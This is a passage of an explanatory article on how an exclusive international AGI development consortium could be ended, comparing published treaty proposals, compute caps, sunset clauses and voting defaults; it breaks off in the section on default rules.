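# Sunset conditions and end states for an exclusive international AGI consortium

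## What an exclusive AGI consortium is and why its ending must be planned

An exclusive AGI consortium is a proposed international body that would develop the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) for a group of governments, which would forbid everyone else to develop it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The idea comes from people who fear that companies and states racing one another will build systems that nobody can control. They argue that a single developer without competitors could go slowly or stop. But a monopoly on such a powerful technology is also dangerous, and the original proposal for a consortium contains no provision for ending it.

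No such consortium exists as of December 2026. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it is voluntary. The latest step under it set dates for hiring auditors and adopting internal controls, as Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Laboratory leaders have called for a slower pace, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a slowdown in one country will probably fall short without an international deal.

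### The basic terms

AGI has no agreed definition, which makes it harder to write a treaty about. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence usually means a system far better than the best human experts at nearly every mental task, but the White House accord uses the term in another sense. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that "Super Intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI in general.

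Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, even when nobody is checking. It is hard partly because engineers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line and cannot determine its aims by reading its code. Hausenloy and colleagues describe such models as black boxes whose abilities are sometimes discovered only after millions of people have started using them.

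A developer makes a model in a training run, in which many specialised chips adjust a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The run is expensive and hard to hide, but the finished weights are cheap to copy, and anyone who copies them has the model.

A training run is usually measured by its total number of calculations, counted in floating point operations, or FLOP. A compute cap is a legal limit on that total. The original proposal set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, or a million billion billion calculations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 32 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would take about 28 hours. Governments worry about capability, but inspectors have no agreed way to measure how close a half-built model is to AGI. Compute serves as a proxy because inspectors can count chips and the hours they run.

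Governments make a consortium exclusive by licensing it to train models above the cap and banning everyone else from doing so. They could also create a joint developer without the ban. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data in such a developer, because the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. Their partnership would compete with American and Chinese developers. If it failed, its members would lose money and influence, but no other developer's legal position would change. If an exclusive consortium ended, however, governments would have to decide who may build what only the consortium was allowed to build before.

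### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium with four features. It would be exclusive, the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. It would put safety ahead of speed and look for new designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. It would be one of the most secure facilities on Earth. Its machines would be cut off from the internet, its researchers would undergo background checks and work in separate compartments, and contracts would keep its scientists from similar work after they leave. Finally, it would be collective, in that any state could join the treaty and share in the benefits, although only a few vetted people would work on the most advanced research.

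Each member state would enforce the ban mainly by ordering the cloud providers on its territory to refuse any training run above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is feasible because providers already track the size of the jobs they host. To make the ban last longer, members would also have to control the chips themselves, by keeping a directory of them and imposing export controls on states that stay outside or break the rules.

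*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first posted before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, places the cap in a three-tier scheme. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC may develop AI. Between that line and a lower "danger threshold", companies may proceed only if they convince a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk is acceptable. Under a weaker regime, the regulator would have to show that the risk is unacceptable. Work below the danger threshold, which Miotti considers the great majority of AI development, continues as before.

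Miotti describes 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, meaning the 2023 version. A treaty that adopted this limit today would therefore bar everyone but the consortium from training new models like those the leading companies now sell. By itself, it would not restrict models that have already been trained.

The consortium would follow its own stop rule. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that it start with the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, and try to build something equally capable and provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable systems. If it could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. They expect the first results to be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, with powerful general-purpose systems following only after the consortium's systems have been judged sufficiently safe. Miotti would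 require "compelling affirmative evidence" that researchers and world leaders can develop powerful AI safely, but concedes that experts do not yet know how to produce such evidence.

### What the proposal leaves open

The stop rule covers only what MAGIC may build. Neither paper gives a date, test or procedure for deciding when anyone else may build again.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the cap on computation over time. Better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same number of calculations, so a fixed cap would gradually stop covering dangerous models. Lowering it would extend the ban to more and more developers, but Hausenloy and colleagues mention no circumstance in which members should raise it. They also set no time limit on the contracts that keep former staff out of the field.

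Miotti is a little more flexible. The cap can change as techniques do, and the signatories would discuss possible changes at meetings held at least once a year. This is the closest either paper comes to an exit, since a meeting that can change the cap could presumably raise it until the ban no longer mattered. But Miotti gives no voting rule or standard for the meeting, and elsewhere leaves setting and updating the cap to MAGIC itself, so the body that holds the monopoly would also decide how far it extends. Miotti also writes that MAGIC allows innovation once leaders and experts have found it safe and beneficial, but doesn't specify whether this means innovation by MAGIC or by everyone.

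The language of both papers suggests a permanent arrangement. Hausenloy and colleagues want the moratorium to be "sustainable in the long-term", and Miotti's draft declaration for governments calls the institution a "long-term solution". Hausenloy and colleagues also cite the phase-outs of leaded petrol and of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In both cases a safer substitute took over and the dangerous product stayed off the market. Applied to AI, the parallel suggests that the ban would continue even after a safe design is found. Other developers might be allowed to use the new design, but they could never return to the old one. Hausenloy and colleagues do not draw that conclusion themselves.

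Hausenloy and colleagues do not appear to endorse a permanent monopoly. They present MAGIC as one possible scenario that could lay the groundwork for long-term regulation, and they set aside both the politics of a moratorium and the legal rules for enforcing it. They were arguing for starting such a body when few governments had considered one. Later proposals do take positions on the end state, but they disagree.

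### Three things that can end

"Ending the consortium" can refer to three separate events. Governments can lift the ban on outsiders, the consortium can stop its own development work, and the organisation can dissolve, in which case its staff, money, chips and weights have to go somewhere. These events can happen at different times, except that the consortium cannot go on developing AI after it dissolves, which leaves six possible situations.

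| Ban on outsiders | Consortium's development work | Organisation | Resulting situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Continues | Exists | One lawful developer, as at the founding |
| In force | Stops | Exists | Nobody may build above the cap, but the body remains to do research or enforce the ban |
| In force | Stops | Dissolves | A prohibition that states must enforce on their own |
| Lifted | Continues | Exists | A public developer competing with private and national ones |
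| Lifted | Stops | Exists | A body that might regulate, inspect or respond to emergencies |
| Lifted | Stops | Dissolves | Development by companies and states under whatever other law applies |

The second row is already part of the MAGIC plan. If the consortium cannot prove its models safe, it stops building, and the ban on everyone else stays in place. So a halt in the consortium's work does not indicate when outsiders may resume theirs. If anything, it is a reason to keep the ban, since it means the best-equipped researchers in the world have failed to find a safe way forward.

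Even if the consortium builds a powerful system and proves it safe, lifting the ban could still be unsafe. The consortium will have shown only that one careful organisation, with heavy security and no rivals, can do this with one design. A company with competitors and impatient investors might not do the same. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs carry a "safety tax", a loss of performance or speed, and they note that the safe designs they have in mind could not compete with black-box systems running on more computing power. This does not matter under the ban, because the consortium has no competitors. Once governments lift it, developers who skip the safe design gain the advantage, and the world could fill up with systems that the consortium's proof, though sound, does not cover.

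The consortium's research could make this worse. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, among other things, that it work on getting today's level of capability out of smaller black-box models. Applying the same methods to the largest models would produce a much more capable system, so Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. The longer the consortium works, the more of this knowledge its documents and staff are likely to hold. Lifting the ban and publishing the research are therefore separate decisions, and doing both on the same day would be riskier than doing either alone.

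Dissolving the organisation creates another difficulty, because Miotti gives MAGIC jobs that have little to do with building AI. It certifies the regulators who supervise the middle tier of developers, and it maintains the emergency system governments could use to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. If the members closed the organisation on the day they lifted the ban, it would stop certifying regulators and running the emergency system just as the number of frontier developers began to rise. A drafter who relies on a single "termination" clause will find this hard to avoid.

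### Why settle it in advance

If a treaty doesn't plan for its own ending, the ban lasts until enough members stop enforcing it, whether or not anyone has shown that other developers can be trusted. It could last far too long. Hausenloy and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to take over a large share of the world's economic tasks, with the gains going to the member states, and governments that depend partly on those gains will be reluctant to declare the monopoly's purpose fulfilled. The ban could also collapse within a month if a large member came to believe that it would do better alone.

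There is still a reasonable argument for not planning the consortium's ending in advance. If experts cannot yet say what proof of safety would look like, any end date written into a treaty now is a guess. Ending too early would free other developers to proceed before they can work safely, while ending too late would prolong the monopoly unnecessarily. States and companies could also prepare in secret for any announced ending. And if negotiators have to agree on how a consortium ends, they may never found one, which supporters of a moratorium would consider the worst outcome.

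This argument is strong against a fixed date but much weaker against a procedure. Before they know what the evidence will show, states can agree on who will judge it, how they will vote and what happens to the ban if they deadlock. They also have more bargaining power before the consortium exists than they will afterwards. A government that dislikes the terms can still refuse to sign, and the countries whose companies lead the field still have their own laboratories. Some years into the monopoly, those laboratories will have stopped frontier work and many of their best researchers may have joined the consortium, which will hold the strongest models and, under Miotti's plan, the power to set the cap.

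## Choosing between a permanent and a temporary monopoly

Governments that want to settle how the monopoly ends before they sign must first decide whether it should end at all. Published plans rarely give a clear yes or no. Some would ban a class of systems for everyone, and others would reserve it for one developer. The wording on how long either restriction would last is brief and easy to misread.

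### The operative words

The clearest plan for a temporary monopoly is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill. It describes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the consortium of governments that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train models using more than 10^27 FLOP.

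MacAskill wants "at least a short-term monopoly on the development of AGI", mainly to get through an intelligence explosion, a dangerous period in which AI systems would do the work of AI researchers and capabilities would improve very fast. A developer without close rivals could slow down during this period, and MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. A single project could also protect its model weights from theft more easily.

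The draft treaty attached to the note describes itself as an "interim arrangement". Definitive arrangements must follow "not more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045", whichever is sooner. The members could meet this deadline by making the monopoly permanent, and the draft contains no rule for what happens if they miss it. The five-year period may also start late, because AGI here means AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts, and AI could take over much of AI research well before that.

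*A Narrow Path* also includes a number of years, but as the minimum time a barrier should hold, and nothing expires when those years end. The first of its three phases, Phase 0 (Safety), consists of national laws and institutions that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence "for the next 20 years". Phase 1 (Stability) adds international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), researchers build the scientific foundations for "transformative AI under human control". Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes the plan as funneling all frontier development through a single international entity, which would make that entity an exclusive consortium like MAGIC. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* gives no point at which other developers regain the right to build at the frontier.

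*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban first and possibly a joint project later. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids everyone, themselves included, to train models above 10^24 FLOP. The draft agreement "shall be of unlimited duration", but it need not be permanent. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles also had unlimited duration, and the United States left it in 2019. They intend the halt to last "until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous". Among the possible conditions for lifting it, they list "the creation of a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

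A body similar to MAGIC would therefore appear at the end of the ban, as a way out of it. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether it would be the only lawful developer, or for how long. Fundamentally revising the ban would require consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either government could keep the ban in place by withholding its consent.

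The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would let companies build higher-risk AI under licence, but only an international joint laboratory could build very high-risk AI. Nobody could build AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity "until sufficient safety measures can be implemented". The proposal sets no such condition for ending the laboratory's monopoly.

Aguirre comes closest to saying "never". Aguirre would keep the "gates" closed to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and above all to superintelligence. Under this proposal, governments would cap the computation behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP and its running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. They would also impose strict liability on the most dangerous developers and license other powerful systems in tiers. Companies could still make "Tool AI", systems that lack one of the three properties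 or that people can reliably control.

This prohibition would apply to any consortium, because Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, however carefully they built it. AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to align the next. Aguirre thinks this would fail even if each step seemed to work, and compares it to a fern trying to get General Motors to serve it. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it, and the child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the company's chief executive.

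Even Aguirre accepts that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely, but he says the decision should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole". So none of these plans commits the world to a permanent monopoly. If one came about, it would more likely be because the drafters included no exit, or made exit depend on an agreement nobody could reach.

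### Plans without a monopoly

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that builds on existing companies. One or more corporations would develop AGI, sell shares to investors around the world and follow safety rules set by the host government, which would promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that property law may hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI, partly because powerful shareholders everywhere would want to defend it. This model would not create a monopoly by treaty, so there would be none to expire.

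Bostrom leaves room for a monopoly. In a version with one leading company, "AGI Corp" could receive subsidies, buy its competitors and benefit from rules that deny them advanced chips, while the American government waived antitrust enforcement. Bostrom is neutral between this and a version with several companies, but gives a reason to keep the number small: if one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it. A dominant AGI Corp might be harder to end than a treaty body, because its shareholders would own it and the host government would have promised not to take it from them.

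The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, departs further from the idea of a consortium. Its "Plan A" delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say they expect superintelligence in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments do not act. They present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and call it the "least bad plan we currently know of".

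Under a plan reported in Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move slowly towards superintelligence. The companies would be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their safety work. On a podcast, Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. The plan is partly exclusive because it would ban runaway intelligence explosions for everybody, but dozens of companies would share the right to work below that limit.

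| Plan | Who may build at the frontier | What is meant to end or change it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | One project, plus anyone it approves | Definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045 | Whether those arrangements keep the monopoly |
| *A Narrow Path* | One international entity, in Aguirre's description | Progress through three phases, the first built to hold for 20 years | When others may build again, if ever |
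| Scher and colleagues | Nobody during the halt | Conditions that might include a monitored global project | Whether that project has rivals |
| Aguirre | Companies, below a cap and short of full AGI | A deliberate decision by humanity | How humanity would take it |
| Bostrom | One company or several | Ordinary law, as it changes | How to break up a dominant company |
| AI Futures Project | Dozens of companies under verified limits | Slow scaling to superintelligence in 2040 | Whether the limits hold with so many developers |

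### One careless project

The case for a permanent monopoly rests on the claim that risk grows with the number of developers. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who builds superintelligence threatens everyone. If so, one careless developer could endanger the world, however careful the others are. Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a global catastrophe in any year. The risk over a decade is then about 1% with one developer and about 21% with twenty-four whose failures are independent. To bring the risk back to 1%, each of the twenty-four would have to be about twenty-four times as safe as the lone developer.

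The consortium's own success would do little to change this, since its proof of safety would not cover other developers' systems. Solving alignment reduces the danger of accidents but may increase that of misuse, and a malicious developer is worse than a careless one, because someone who intends mass murder would find an aligned system more useful than an unreliable one.

Opening the field too early would also be very hard to undo. Aguirre warns that a level of capability is exceedingly difficult to roll back once it has spread. By contrast, governments that keep the monopoly too long can still open the field later.

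This is a strong case for stopping outsiders but a weaker one for letting one body continue forever. If Aguirre is right that no one can control superintelligence, then building it should be prohibited for everyone, including the consortium. If someone can control it, the choice depends on how much safer a single developer would be than many. Forethought says that putting an international bureaucracy in charge could lead to AI takeover through incompetence. Plan A relies on the hope that slow progress and public scrutiny would make each of many companies much safer than it is in a race. No one has measured either effect for AI this capable.

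Risks to a monopoly also accumulate over time. If a consortium had a 1 in 200 chance each year of falling under the control of one government or faction, it would have about a 39% chance of doing so within a century. The annual risk is invented for illustration, like the figures above. Supporters of permanence often count the dangers of many developers over many years but assume that a single developer will stay as it was when it was founded.

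The ban would also have to cover smaller and smaller amounts of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for a decade, a result that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^19. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second could do that in less than five hours. Enforcement would have to move from large data centres to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and they think nobody should.

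Scher and colleagues' remedy is to ban the research that makes training more efficient. A ban that applies to everyone can include this research, though it would hold back some science. An exclusive consortium would have difficulty adopting the remedy, because developing frontier AI involves this kind of research, and every leak or departing employee could bring the five-hour training run closer. Plan A would instead publish the research, which lets outsiders check the companies' work but also teaches potential cheats how to get by with fewer chips. The AI Futures Project and Scher and colleagues can't both be right about research unless verification catches the small projects that published methods would make possible.

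A monopoly that is permanent on paper may not last long. Scher and colleagues accept that even the halt they propose might not last as long as necessary, and that leaders may have to choose between waiting while a covert project advances and building superintelligence themselves. That is a reason to use the time a monopoly provides to prepare for other developers, whatever duration the treaty sets.

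### Power, progress and consent

In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann names two ways the transition to advanced AI could fail: "unilateral domination" and "competitive erosion". A permanent monopoly protects against competitive erosion but makes unilateral domination more likely. If the consortium succeeded, it would hold a system able to do most human work, and the law would bar anyone else from building a system to counter it. Forethought wants no single country to end up controlling superintelligence, because of the risk of world dictatorship. It argues that a coalition of democracies is less prone to this than one democracy, since each member fears the others and will insist on checks.

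Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their plan concentrates power by arguing that perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built on the present course, whereas nobody would control it during a halt. This is a good answer, but only for a ban that covers everyone, because such a ban protects people by keeping the system from being built. Supporters of a permanent monopoly cannot use the same argument, since an exclusive consortium is meant to build that system.

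Ending the monopoly wouldn't necessarily spread power. If the members lifted the ban while one company or state was well ahead, they might replace an overseen monopoly with one that answered to far fewer people. A treaty that simply let outsiders build AGI wouldn't prevent this, but Plan A at least deals with the danger by letting dozens of companies catch up before superintelligence arrives.

A monopoly would lose some innovation, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little, because narrow tools well below the computation limit can provide much of what they want from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. A consortium could also share the results of its own frontier work. Still, a single developer has fewer ideas than fifty developers and less reason to try unusual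 ones, and Aguirre concedes that some cures would take longer, which is "a real cost".

Aguirre's main answer to that drawback is that if some great benefit does require AGI, humanity can wait until it can have the benefit safely, and almost everyone will still live to enjoy it. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on the wait ending, since otherwise the benefit is lost altogether. People who defend a long monopoly on these grounds are therefore defending a temporary one, even if they can't yet say when it should end.

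Legitimacy also favours a transition, though less clearly than it might seem. MacAskill admits that the proposed founders are "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends the choice as perhaps the only feasible one. That defence suits an emergency but gets weaker every year the arrangement continues, particularly since the United States could decide most matters by itself. However, the plan does offer outsiders something in return, including a 10% share of the equity for countries in good standing.

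But supporters of joint projects also appeal to legitimacy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a partnership between the United States and its allies could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single states. In the later phases of his plan, the partnership would absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries, a sequence that leads towards fewer developers. If the alternative to the consortium is a handful of private companies, lifting the ban could leave most people with less say.

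Bostrom estimates how unequal ownership would be using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96 worldwide. Stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so an investor-owned company would be slightly less unequal, though both figures are very high. The comparison is useful as an argument against a purely American project, but it is much less informative about an international consortium that reserves shares for poorer countries.

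The best argument for a transition may be that the people who negotiate the treaty will know less about advanced AI than the people who later have to live under it. A permanent monopoly would bind later governments to a judgement made before anyone had seen the systems it covers. MacAskill lists avoiding the lock-in of major decisions among the project's aims, and calling the treaty interim is one way to do that.

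Opening the field also has irreversible effects, because released weights can't be recalled. Respect for later generations is therefore a reason to keep both choices available for as long as possible, rather than to end the monopoly as early as possible. This means the monopoly must be able to end but must not end by accident. Plan A emphasises reversibility for the same reason, although it is hard to see how governments could reverse the publication of all AI research.

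### The facts that would decide it

People would disagree less about whether the monopoly should be permanent if they knew how much safety costs. If the consortium found a reliable method that added 2% to the cost of a training run, governments could require it of every developer, and few companies would risk their licence to save so little. If the method doubled the cost or made the system half as useful, the danger from a single careless project would return when the ban ended. Nobody can estimate the cost yet. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows how to align advanced AI.

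The competitive disadvantage of a safe method depends partly on the law. Aguirre favours systems assembled from parts that people can understand, and accepts that these may take more engineering than one giant network trained with enormous computation. A cap on computation rules out the giant network, so the more transparent design can become the practical choice. If this is right, governments could end the consortium's exclusivity and keep a cap for everyone, including the consortium. The safe method would then not have to win in an open market, but governments would have to enforce the cap, which gets harder as algorithms improve.

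Even if aligning AI took few resources, some people would still want to use it to do harm. Whether the monopoly can be temporary then depends on how quickly defenders can act once a capability spreads. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems against attack, but they expect a period in which AI can break into systems that other AI has not yet repaired. A monopoly could shorten that period by giving defenders new capabilities first. For biological weapons, they fear that attack may stay cheaper than defence. If so, no founding period would be long enough. Governments would have to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities under any end state, permanently if necessary, while opening other work.

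The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* calls the balance between offence and defence crucial in a world with several powerful AI developers. It adds that many alignment projects seem to rely on defence having the advantage, though little work has gone into finding out whether it does. Plan A and Bostrom's multi-company version depend on that advantage more than a consortium does, because they put powerful systems in more hands.

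The remaining uncertainty is whether the members could control a successful consortium. Forethought proposes spreading data centres across the founding countries, giving the leaders of every founding country switches to shut them down, and, if technically feasible, dividing encrypted weights among the founders. These measures are meant chiefly to stop the United States from taking over the project, and they have no track record at this scale. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AGI project and that, as far as the public knew, no government was either.

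The case for caution depends on the consortium being accountable to its members. Keeping the monopoly too long is a safer mistake than ending it too early only while the members can still end it when they choose. Once the consortium, or the government that dominates it, can ignore a vote to open the field, an extra year of exclusivity is as hard to reverse as a leak of model weights.

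## Writing the expiry rule

If governments want to be able to end the monopoly but don't want it to end by accident, the treaty's expiry rule has to cover both. The rule sets when exclusivity ends, and it should also set what happens to exclusivity by default if the members can't agree. National lawmakers call this kind of provision a sunset clause.

### Six ways to write it

If the treaty takes effect at the start of 2030 with a fixed term of ten years, exclusivity ends on the last day of 2039, whatever the members have learned by then, and those who want to keep it must negotiate a new treaty. Nobody can dispute whether the date has passed, but it may have nothing to do with whether other developers can work safely, and they can all race to be ready for it.

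A renewable term also ends on a date, but the members can extend it without a new treaty. Drafters can have exclusivity end unless the members vote to renew it, or continue for another term unless they vote to stop it. The vote takes place on the same day either way, but if it fails, the monopoly ends under the first rule and continues under the second.

Under a release condition, exclusivity ends when a certifier finds that a stated condition has been met, for example that developers outside the consortium can use its safety methods reliably. That might happen in 2033 or never. If the members disagree about the evidence, exclusivity continues during the dispute.

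Drafters can also combine a date with a condition. Under "2039 or the condition, whichever comes first", exclusivity ends early if the certifier finds the condition met in 2034, and it ends in 2039 even if all the evidence by then suggests that other developers are dangerous. Under "whichever comes later", 2039 is the earliest possible end, and the monopoly lasts forever if the condition is never met. Forethought's deadline is the earlier of two dates, five years after AGI or 2045, while the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* are a minimum.

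A scheduled review only commits the members to meet. They might discuss exclusivity every five years and change it if they agree to, but it continues if they don't agree. Miotti's proposed yearly meeting on the compute cap is this kind of review.

The last design is for founders who want a release condition but can't yet write one. They impose the ban at once and use a limited first term to work out the conditions for lifting it. Finke (2026) recommends this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, drawing on the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Governments didn't know enough in 1985 to commit to specific cuts, so in the Vienna Convention they committed to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did, Finke would reverse the order, imposing restrictions first and setting the conditions for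 relaxing them later.

### How long treaties usually last

Treaties with an end date are common. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, mostly from the last decades of the twentieth century. More than half of these agreements have a limited duration. About half of security treaties do, and the average term is five years, according to *Networked Nonproliferation* (Onderco), which takes the figures from an earlier study by Koremenos.

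Koremenos argues that states limit an agreement's term because they often can't predict who will gain from it or how it will work in practice. A limited term lets them commit seriously for a while, see how the agreement turns out, and then renegotiate. That earlier study, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested this on a random sample of agreements and found that limited terms become more likely as uncertainty rises. An AGI consortium would be an extreme case, since its founders would not know what it will build, when, or who will benefit most.

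The coffee agreements of the Cold War are Koremenos's main example. In 1962 coffee-exporting countries agreed on quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but African producers, whose output was growing fast, did not want the shares fixed. A limited term settled the argument, because each side could accept the quotas for a few years. The countries changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first and last agreements. Koremenos also thinks the United States would probably have refused to join an agreement without an end date.

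Limited terms also seem to shorten negotiations, which governments worried about an AI race would have good reason to want. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compared a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. The end date may not explain the whole difference, since easy subjects could produce both short talks and treaties with end dates. The sample also contains only agreements that states reached, so it can't show how often a demand for permanence makes a negotiation fail.

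A lapse in exclusivity over AI could be harder to reverse than a lapse in a coffee agreement. When a coffee agreement lapses, prices swing for a season and the exporters can negotiate another, but if exclusivity lapses for a year, other developers may train and publish models that nobody can recall, and a new treaty would have to account for them. Koremenos's research is therefore a good reason to plan for renegotiation, but a much weaker reason to let the ban expire while the members negotiate.

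### Finke's survey and recommendation

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, is the most direct study of how an agreement to limit AI should end. It assumes a cap on training compute rather than an exclusive consortium, with China and the members of NATO as signatories and a few weaker states outside. It also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so countries comply mainly to protect their reputations.

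Finke looked for precedents in the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate and the two ozone treaties. None contains criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. Their exit terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before then.

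The treaties differ in details that would matter to a drafter. START had a term of 15 years, which the parties could extend by five. The ABM Treaty had no time limit, but either party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, and the United States did so in 2002. A country that leaves the NPT releases only itself, whereas under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 one country's notice ended the limits on warships for all parties. Japan gave that notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later, less than 15 years after it was signed. Finke's appendix wrongly says Japan gave notice after 24 years. Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice to withdraw, not the six months Finke gives.

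Finke then judges possible release conditions, which the paper calls relaxation conditions, by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or someone tries to keep the ban in place. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke would weight the criteria in that order, from most to least important.

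| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
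| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgements, and they aren't always consistent. For example, Finke rates the precedent for having no release condition as medium in the table but low in the text. The general pattern is still plausible. A fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of danger. The only condition Finke rates high on accuracy is "progress in preparedness", which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. However, nobody has yet defined how much progress is enough. Finke sketches several candidate safety tests but recommends none.

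The condition in the row on a global AI project can't be used to end an exclusive consortium. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits, so meeting the condition would create such a consortium.

Finke recommends a first term of five years. During that time the signatories set up an organisation that proposes release conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories can't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke wants the signatories, not the new organisation, to approve the conditions because some governments will worry about AI much more than others, and conditions they all accept are less likely to be far too strict or lax.

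A country could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when the outsider started building could be free to act by the time it finished. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave this clause out, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty did fairly well without one. But that treaty is a precedent only for binding countries for a first term, because after that any one of them could end it for all.

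Finke's plan has a serious gap because it doesn't say what happens if the signatories agree neither to extend nor to terminate, or if they still have no conditions after seven years. Saying that the agreement "should end after 5 years" suggests that the limits would lapse. If so, a government could get rid of them by rejecting every condition the organisation proposes. Finke does suggest that approval by some of the signatories could be enough, which would make it harder for one government to block the conditions.

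### Why the default matters most

Suppose nine governments, the number of founders in Forethought's plan, vote on a proposal that needs unanimity. If each independently has a 90% chance of favouring it, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The proposal therefore fails about 61% of the time, even though each member is very likely to support it.

The default will probably prevail even when nearly all the governments want the opposite. With the same level of support for changing the default in either case, the monopoly will probably end if exclusivity expires unless renewed, and will probably survive if exclusivity continues unless ended.

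A lower voting threshold makes the default less important, but only when most members agree.

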